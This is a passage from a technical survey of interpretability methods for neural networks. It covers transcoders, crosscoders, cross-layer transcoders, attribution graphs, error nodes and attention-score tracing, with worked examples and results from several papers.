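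Ge and colleagues use a different pruning rule. Their method works backwards from the output in a single pass and removes a latent as soon as its attribution falls below a threshold, so nothing gets credit for acting through a latent that has already been removed. On 20 prompts, it recovered more of the model's output than ordinary attribution did with circuits of the same size.

The prompts came from a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". Earlier work had treated the version that begins "When John and Mary" as the same task. Ge and colleagues found that the model uses the same attention heads in both versions, but completely different latents. In the second version, one latent marks "Mary" as a name that comes after "and", and later heads use this mark to find the name and copy it. That can't work in the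 first version, where the name after "and" is the wrong answer. Ge and colleagues analysed only one example of each version in detail, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda find out what a latent responds to without using any prompt, by taking the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every vocabulary token. The resulting scores, which they call a de-embedding, measure each token's direct effect on the latent. For one layer-0 latent, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all parts of European surnames and most of them Polish.

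De-embeddings are less informative for latents in later layers, because much of what activates those latents comes from earlier attention and MLP layers rather than directly from the embedding. To interpret a later latent, one can find the layer-0 latents with the largest virtual weights to it and read their de-embeddings. The same method works through an attention head if one first transforms the later latent's encoder vector by the head's matrix.

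### The 2024 comparisons with SAEs

Transcoders would not be much use if their latents were worse than those of SAEs or if they reproduced the MLP less well. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda first compared the latents, taking 50 random ones from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the input to the same MLP. The transcoder and the SAE had similar L0 (44 and 48) and almost the same next-token loss. The researchers shuffled the latents and, without knowing whether each came from the transcoder or the SAE, judged whether the text that activated it most had a clear pattern.

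| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| – of these, respond to a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The difference of three in the top row is too small to favour either method. The difference in single-token latents is more interesting, because we learn little from a latent that fires on every instance of one token. Excluding those latents, the transcoder had 35 interpretable latents and the SAE had 22. This comparison covers only one layer of one model, and it depends on what a human judge counts as a pattern.

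They then trained several transcoders and several MLP-output SAEs, with different sparsity penalties, for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with that of each transcoder or SAE and measured the model's next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens. At any given L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models.

However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and, for lack of compute, reused it for SAEs. They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. The result is good evidence that transcoders are not much worse than SAEs, which was the main thing to establish, but weaker evidence that they are better.

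### Blind case studies

To test the circuits, the researchers tried to work out what randomly chosen latents in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small do without seeing any text that activates them. They could use virtual weights, de-embeddings, and the paths active on a prompt, but they knew each prompt and token only by number. Without the text, they couldn't look for a circuit that fit the examples and ignore the parts that didn't.

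In one case, they chose a prompt on which the latent fired strongly at token 37. The main contributions from that token came from two layer-0 latents, and the de-embeddings of both were dominated by semicolons. A layer-6 latent also contributed, and its strongest connections from layer 0 were to the same two semicolon latents. Attention brought in information from earlier tokens:

| Token | Evidence | Inference |
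| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | De-embedding topped by an opening bracket | Opening bracket |
| 35 | A layer-6 latent with connections from latents for Eastern European and English surnames | Surname |
| 36 | De-embedding topped by years such as 1973 and 1971 | Year |
| 37 | De-embeddings topped by semicolons | Semicolon |

They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a latent for words like "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When they then read the actual text, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in the first prompt, and the other top examples also fitted the guess.

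They did nine such studies. In seven of them they also banned information about which layer-0 latents were active on a prompt, because those latents mostly respond to single tokens and can give away much of the text. By their own count, five studies were successes, two were mostly successes and two were failures. The four that fell short are the more informative ones:

| Guess from the circuit | What the text showed | Outcome |
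| --- | --- | --- |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things, in general | Mostly a success |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Sciences in general, such as chemistry and psychology | Failure |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Varied local context | Failure |

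In the first three cases, the researchers identified the right subject but misjudged how broad it was. In the last case, nearly all the contributions came from other tokens through attention, and several of the paths the researchers followed led to latents with no obvious relation to each other. Their guess matched many of the strongest examples but not the weaker ones.

### Fixed weights in an approximate model

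The "caught" latent also behaved differently when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. All its top examples used "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With the transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so much of the distinction between the two uses was lost. The virtual weights in those layers are the same on every input, but they describe a network that treats the two sentences as much more alike than GPT-2 does.

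The citation latent shows a milder version of the problem. Many of its top examples had a comma before the year, but the researchers' circuits had never included a comma. In a test citation, the latent's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so omitting it from the circuits was correct. With transcoders in the earlier layers, both activations were about 4.9. The comma still made little difference, but the activations fell by more than half. The loss comparison with SAEs replaced only one MLP at a time, so it could not reveal errors that build up over eight layers.

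Even a transcoder with a small average error may compute its output differently from the MLP. Suppose that two properties almost always occur together in the training text and the MLP uses only one of them. An encoder vector that detects the other would predict the output nearly as well, so the loss would hardly increase. The virtual weights would then show a stable, readable dependence that the model doesn't have. Some large virtual weights are also just interference between latents that never fire on the same text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstruct better than pruned sets of the model's own neurons but follow the original model less faithfully, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee the most faithful replacement.

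A fixed connection is therefore best read as a prediction about which latents should matter in the original model on untried inputs. One can test the prediction by running the model on those inputs, as the researchers did with "caught".

### The greater-than task

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda also re-examined a behaviour that other researchers had analysed in terms of neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts two digits that make the second year later than the first. The earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this behaviour.

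Consistent with this, the transcoder paths led to latents in layer 10, which received information about the first year through one attention head in layer 9. The researchers then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the layer-10 latents whose activations varied most. The virtual weights through that head connected these latents to layer-0 latents with two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. This connection is unlikely to be an accident, because it came from the weights alone and only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

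Each of the three latents that varied most responds to years in a certain range, raises the logits of later years and lowers the logits of earlier ones. Together they suggest how the MLP could perform the comparison, at least approximately, with a handful of latents that each cover part of the century.

To see whether this description was more compact than one using neurons, the researchers kept only the *k* latents with the most variable activations, set the rest to zero, and did the same with neurons. They scored each version by the probability it gave to years after the first one, minus the probability it gave to that year and earlier ones. A few latents recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But even the complete transcoder scored lower than the original MLP.

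The advantage over neurons also ended at the 24th latent, which made performance drop sharply. Unlike the three most variable latents, it raised the logits of all years by similar amounts, which the researchers suggest might explain the drop. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score uses probabilities calculated over the years alone, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. The damage must come from the small differences between years, or from the latent's effect on the final layer and the last LayerNorm. Performance recovered when the researchers removed this latent, but they knew to remove it only because they had seen the score fall. High variance is evidently an imperfect guide to which latents perform a task.

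### Skip transcoders

Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a sparse network needs many latents to imitate even a simple linear map. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced the skip transcoder, which handles this part separately:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{\text{skip}}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + W_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

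A skip transcoder adds a matrix that maps the input directly to the output and is trained together with the latents. (The similarly named Skip SAE is an ordinary transcoder without this matrix.) The study compared SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M and 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders, with no loss of interpretability.

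The study measured interpretability automatically, so it could score about 500 latents at a time instead of 50. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it. A model then uses the description in two tests. In detection, it judges which new passages activate the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Both kinds of transcoder scored higher than SAEs on both tests, and the SAE scores varied more. This is stronger evidence for transcoder latents than the 2024 comparison because it covers more models and many more latents.

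But these scores concern only when a latent fires, which depends on its encoder. They don't measure whether its decoder direction or its connections are right, and the study did no circuit experiments. The skip path would also complicate such experiments, because an earlier latent could affect a later one directly or through *W*<sub>skip</sub>. Both connections are the same on every input, but the one through *W*<sub>skip</sub> has no latents along the way to interpret, and a more effective skip path carries more of the MLP's computation.

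The decoder directions are harder to check, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model designed so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder trained on this MLP had a final error 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and the average similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher. The test probably favours the transcoder somewhat, because the MLP is itself a sparsely active network, which a transcoder can copy. Still, it shows that predicting the output from the input can recover real components better than reconstructing the output from itself.

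### Transcoders in an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise over several steps (four in this study). Its first 19 blocks process text and image tokens in separate streams, each with its own MLPs, and only attention moves information between them. The researchers trained one transcoder for each block and stream. They also gave each transcoder the step number, which scales and shifts its input, because an MLP's inputs change a lot between steps. Without the step number, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents.

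Their comparison with SAEs is better controlled than the one from 2024. At an early, a middle and a late block, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs for each stream, with the same architecture and training setup, so that only the objective differed. In all six cases, transcoders had a similar or slightly lower error at the same L0, so after two more years of work, researchers had still found neither a large advantage nor a disadvantage in reconstruction.

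To trace circuits, Mazur and colleagues split a latent's pre-activation into contributions from earlier latents, as is done in language models, and from the transcoders' errors. They held attention constant, so the connections apply to only one prompt and one step. For latents in the image stream, earlier latents accounted for 46% of the total and error terms for 30%. Most of the rest came from the model's inputs or from connections that the researchers had pruned. For latents in the text stream, earlier latents accounted for 84%.

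They still make correct predictions. Over the four steps, the share of attribution that came from the text stream fell from 89.9% to 5.4%, which suggests that changes to text latents should work only early on. Suppressing the text latents for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none of 36. (Other researchers had already shown by different methods that the prompt matters most in the early steps.)

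Negative connections were also useful. One text latent fires on the word "dog" and has negative connections to latents for cats. Suppressing the dog latents on prompts that asked for a dog usually removed the dog but produced a cat in only 1 of 36 images. When the researchers suppressed the dog latents less strongly and also reversed the latent that inhibits cats, they got a cat in 36.1% of images. Because the suppression strength also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the inhibiting latent.

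The most careful test of the connections used FLUX's tendency to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a latent for red regions of the image together with three text latents, and varied how they chose the three. One method took the strongest relevant contributors from the circuit. Another, which needs no circuit, took the latents that most often fired together with the red one. They generated 240 images with each method, and an annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them.

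| Latents suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red latent only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red latent and three that fire with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red latent and three from the circuit | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The circuit's main benefit was that it did less damage to the rest of the image. This benefit did not hold for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the circuit destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images, probably because a strawberry is hard to recognise without the features that also make it red.

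## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Researchers who trace a prompt through per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose latents write only to their own layer's MLP output, often find the same latent at one layer after another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a language model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a seven-step path consisting entirely of latents for Copenhagen. Such a path takes a long time to read and explains little, and a single missing latent breaks it.

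The repetition probably comes from the model itself. In many transformers the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each sublayer rescales the stream before using it, so whatever an early layer wrote becomes a smaller share of what later layers read. Later MLPs can keep information readable by writing it again, and the separate transcoder trained on each of those MLPs learns its own latent for that information.

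### One dictionary for every layer

One way to avoid the duplicates is to share a dictionary between layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE per model on the residual stream after every layer. Most of the models were from the Pythia family. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a latent had the same encoder vector and decoder direction at every layer. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the stream changes gradually from layer to layer.

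Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But on any one token, a latent was usually active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured this with the variance of the layer number. A latent that fires at layer 3 on one token and layer 9 on another has a high variance across tokens but none within either token. On average, a latent's variance across all tokens was 54–88% of the total variance for all latents together, depending on the model. Its variance within a single token was about 1–10% of its variance across tokens.

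They suggest that the model's representation of a feature drifts from layer to layer, so that a fixed encoder vector soon stops matching it. They tried to correct for this with existing linear maps that translate each layer's stream into the form it has at the last layer, but the overall pattern remained. The activation function may also contribute. Their SAE kept only the 32 largest activations at each layer, so a latent could become inactive because others had larger activations, even if its feature was still present.

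### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets the direction change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each latent a separate encoder vector and a separate decoder direction at every layer, but only one activation:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

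**x**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the stream at layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus an L1 penalty that weights each activation by the sum of the lengths of its latent's decoder directions. A multi-layer SAE identifies a feature across layers by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the tokens on which it occurs.

| Method | What a latent reads | What the latents predict |
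| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | One activation vector | The same vector |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Crosscoder | The stream at many layers | The stream at those same layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | The MLP outputs at that layer and every later one |

On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers share a lot of structure. It needed about twice as much training compute to reach a given loss, but it described the activity of the whole model with far fewer active latents. Most latents' decoder directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent was strong. This fits Lawson and colleagues' explanation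 of why the latents in their own work seldom stayed active from one layer to the next.

The same note gives a hypothetical example of how a crosscoder can reduce the number of latents. Two features are present in the residual stream, MLPs in two middle layers combine them into a third, and all three then persist. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13, and most of the connections between them would only show a feature causing itself one layer later.

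An ordinary crosscoder makes it hard to trace causes because a latent's activation depends on every layer, including layers after the ones it helps to explain. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried versions, including the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one encoder for each layer, and a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer. If **x**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the stream that layer ℓ's encoder reads and **y**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the output of that layer's MLP, then the latents' activations and the reconstruction are

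$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Latents from layers 1 to ℓ all contribute to the reconstruction at layer ℓ, so Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\|\mathbf{D}_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

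**D**<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty, regardless of its exact strength or how many layers it writes to. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

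The CLT can lower this penalty by merging duplicate features. As an example, we can use a model with two MLPs and ignore attention and normalisation. The embedding of "Copenhagen" is the vector **u**. The first MLP responds to **u** by writing 2**d**, where **d** is a direction perpendicular to **u** that represents Copenhagen. The second MLP writes 1.5 times the amount of **d** it receives, or 3**d**, which brings the total in the residual stream to 5**d**.

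| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent at layer 1 | Reads **u**, fires at 1, writes 2**d** to the first output | Reads **u**, fires at 1, writes 2**d** to the first output and 3**d** to the second |
| Latent at layer 2 | Reads **d**, fires at 2, writes 3**d** to the second output | None |
| Longest path | Embedding → latent → latent → answer | Embedding → latent → answer |
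| Sparsity penalty | About 2λ | About λ |

Both versions reconstruct the two outputs exactly. The CLT does so with one latent at half the penalty, but it leaves out the step in which the second MLP responds to the first. Similarly, on the real Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaced the seven-step path with latents at layer 1. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the answer was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

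The disadvantage of a CLT is that it has more parameters. For a model with 17 MLPs, a set of PLTs needs 17 decoder matrices and a CLT needs 153. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. They found that CLTs did as well as PLTs trained with the same compute on some measures and better on others, because a CLT needs fewer latents.

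### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLTs had 10 million latents for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On the research model, about 88 latents were active per token and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. On Haiku, about 235 were active and the error was 21.7%.

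Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. An error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs. The research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, more often than replacements built from PLTs or from the model's most active neurons. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, and tokens the original got wrong, on which they would probably agree less often.

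A matching rate of 50% is impressive for a network with no MLPs of its own, but it is too low for anyone to study the replacement and assume that the original works the same way. Vision models show how much of the difficulty comes from errors adding up. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs and PLTs on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. It processes an image as a set of patch tokens plus one summary token, from which it takes the answer. They tested two 12-layer versions of CLIP that differ in patch size. On the version with larger patches, their CLTs captured about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The table gives the percentage of images that this version classified correctly in two datasets:

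| MLP outputs replaced | CIFAR-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, PLTs | ImageNet-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, PLTs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 62.08 | 61.10 | 80.44 | 80.02 |
| All layers, summary token only | 61.74 | 61.40 | 80.86 | 80.46 |
| All layers, all tokens | 51.12 | 53.89 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Replacing the last five layers did almost no harm, but replacing all twelve lowered performance by about 8 to 12 percentage points. Replacing the summary token's MLP outputs at every layer was also harmless, but this is an easier test because the patches keep their real MLP outputs and the summary token still receives information from them through attention. In the full replacement, the CLT did slightly worse than the PLTs.

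### Building an attribution graph

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected version of the replacement model, which they call the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction. In the local replacement model, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values and add the differences back in. The local replacement model therefore has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match doesn't measure the quality of the CLT, because the corrections would produce it even with a very bad one.

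The nodes in the prompt's attribution graph are token embeddings, active latents, the corrections (called error nodes), and the most likely output tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because it is a fixed vector whose causes are not traced.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each latent's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from latent *s* to latent *t* is one such contribution. As with ordinary transcoders, it is the source's activation times a weight, but a CLT latent may have written to several layers before *t* reads the stream:

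$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here **d**<sub>s</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> is the vector that *s* writes at layer ℓ, **e**<sub>t</sub> is the encoder vector of *t*, and *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> combines all the routes between them, directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. In the Copenhagen example, a third-layer latent with encoder vector **d** would receive 2 from the first write and 3 from the second, and the graph would show a single edge of weight 5.

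Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If 80% of an output's input comes from some latent, and 50% of that latent's input comes from the token "Digital", then the path from "Digital" to the output has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If *A* is now the matrix of scaled edges, its square gives the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and so on, and the sum has a simple closed form:

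$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the most important edges between them until they account for 98% of the remaining influence. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Because the algorithm ignores the signs of the edges, a latent that strongly suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it.

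A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing, so researchers group related latents by hand into supernodes. They may group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections, depending on what matters for the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

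Some grouping seems unavoidable with latents this specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents were even narrower in larger CLTs. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different latents on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether the same mechanism operates in each.

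### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

One of the published graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

The graph begins with latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three latents are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later latents, so they form one supernode.

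Attention heads carry this information from each word to the end of the prompt. There, the "Digital" supernode feeds latents that promote tokens starting with D, and the "Analytics" supernode feeds a latent that promotes tokens with A as the second letter. Both also feed a group of latents that promote tokens starting with "DA", and "Group" contributes its G in the same way. These latents feed latents for "DAG", which raise the logit of the correct token. Two other groups of latents also raise it, one representing being inside an acronym and the other representing an acronym that has begun with N, which the model must not repeat.

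The three words also have direct edges to the output, through attention heads alone. The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are fixed.

When the researchers suppressed supernodes in the original model, the later supernodes and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted. But the diagram with labelled boxes omits parts of the pruned graph that they considered necessary but uninteresting. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's answer the parts in the diagram could produce alone.

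### How much runs through error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a full graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. In the pruning example, this was 0.4 for the path from "Digital". The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring, separately for each important node, how much of its input comes from something other than an error node.

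For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the scores before pruning were as follows:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLT, 10 million latents | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million latents | 0.78 | 0.37 |

So even with a CLT, 39% of the influence on this answer came from error nodes. The two dictionaries have almost the same completeness, which suggests the CLT explains each step only slightly better than the PLTs do. Its advantage in the replacement score may come mainly from having fewer steps. If 80% of the input at each step comes from latents or embeddings, about 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four.

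Pruning lowers the scores further because the researchers count whatever they remove as error. A graph for another invented acronym had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning settings reduced it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

Error nodes sometimes make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind, but unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

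A good replacement score also doesn't mean that the replacement model works well without corrections from the original, as an explanation of the original's behaviour should. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations that replicated the method in 2025, found that the score can fall even as the replacement model's predictions get closer to the original's. They fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to keep the predictions close when every MLP is replaced. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and judges the replacement model by comparing its predictions with the original's.

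### Interference

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, while virtual weights are the same on every input and so ought to give a more general picture. The virtual weight between two CLT latents is the dot product of the later latent's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier latent's decoder vectors for layers before the later latent's layer.

In practice, most lists of large virtual weights are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games. The cause is probably interference. Millions of latents share the stream in superposition, so two unrelated ones may have a large dot product by chance. If they never fire on the same text, the large weight between them doesn't affect the model's output, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

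They checked this with 1,000 latents and about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected latents that never fired on the same token in the sample. Some of those pairs might fire together on rarer text, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

One remedy is to weight each connection by how active the earlier latent is when the later one fires:

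$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

TWERA is short for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activation of latent *i*, counting tokens in proportion to how strongly latent *j* fires on them. Three made-up connections to the same latent *j* show what the correction does:

| Latent *i* | Virtual weight | Average activation when *j* fires | TWERA |
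| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated, never fires with *j* | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps to activate *j* | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Always prevents *j* from firing | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the accidental connection and keeps the useful one, but it also removes the inhibitor, because the inhibitor keeps the two latents from ever firing together. For the game latent, many more of the top connections were interpretable after the correction. However, some had tiny virtual weights and ranked high only because the latents often fired together. In those cases TWERA mostly measures correlation, which virtual weights were supposed to improve on.

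Restricting the set of latents works better. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the latents active on at least ten prompts. Most of the virtual weights between these latents made sense. In Haiku, for instance, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a latent that fires when the problem contains both. That latent feeds latents for sums ending in 5. Other latents represent the approximate size of the sum, which together with the last digit gives 95 as the answer to 36 + 59.

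This approach needs a task with a clear boundary, and its results depend on the dictionary. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Training a sparse dictionary does not reward preserving such a shape, and the dictionary may split it into many latents for particular combinations of digits.

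### Explaining attention scores

Fixing the attention patterns keeps the graph linear but leaves out how the model determines where to attend, which is sometimes most of the computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the attribution graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why attention went to "Sally" rather than another word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly shows that the answer "B" came from the option labelled B, but not how the model identified B as correct.

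Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to include this step. Before normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the stream at two tokens, the query (where the head is gathering information) and the key (where it might find some). For a standard head the score is **x**<sub>q</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*W*<sub>QK</sub>**x**<sub>k</sub>, where *W*<sub>QK</sub> is a fixed matrix. Writing both stream vectors as sums of SAE latents turns the score into a sum over pairs:

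$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

If latent *i* is active at the query with strength *a*<sub>i</sub> and latent *j* is active at the key with strength *b*<sub>j</sub>, the pair adds *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub> times its weight in the matrix to the score. For example, if a latent for "Mary" has strength 2 at the query, a latent for "the token after Mary" has strength 3 at the key, and the pair's weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 such pairs, which the researchers sort by the size of their contributions.

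Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. Finding out is impractical with transcoders, because an edge between distant layers can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer in between. With ten heads per layer and five layers, there are 11<sup>5</sup>, or about 161,000, combinations. They avoided this problem by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. But edges that pass through an MLP are then local derivatives again, with the weaknesses that transcoders were meant to remove. They had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding sparse dictionaries for attention, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

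For "Aunt Sally", the pairs show that heads at "Sally" first attend back to "Aunt", because latents for first names on the query side match latents for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. This gives the "Sally" token a latent for the name of an aunt or uncle. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to name tokens, especially names of aunts and uncles. In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" latents, more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model produced those latents, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

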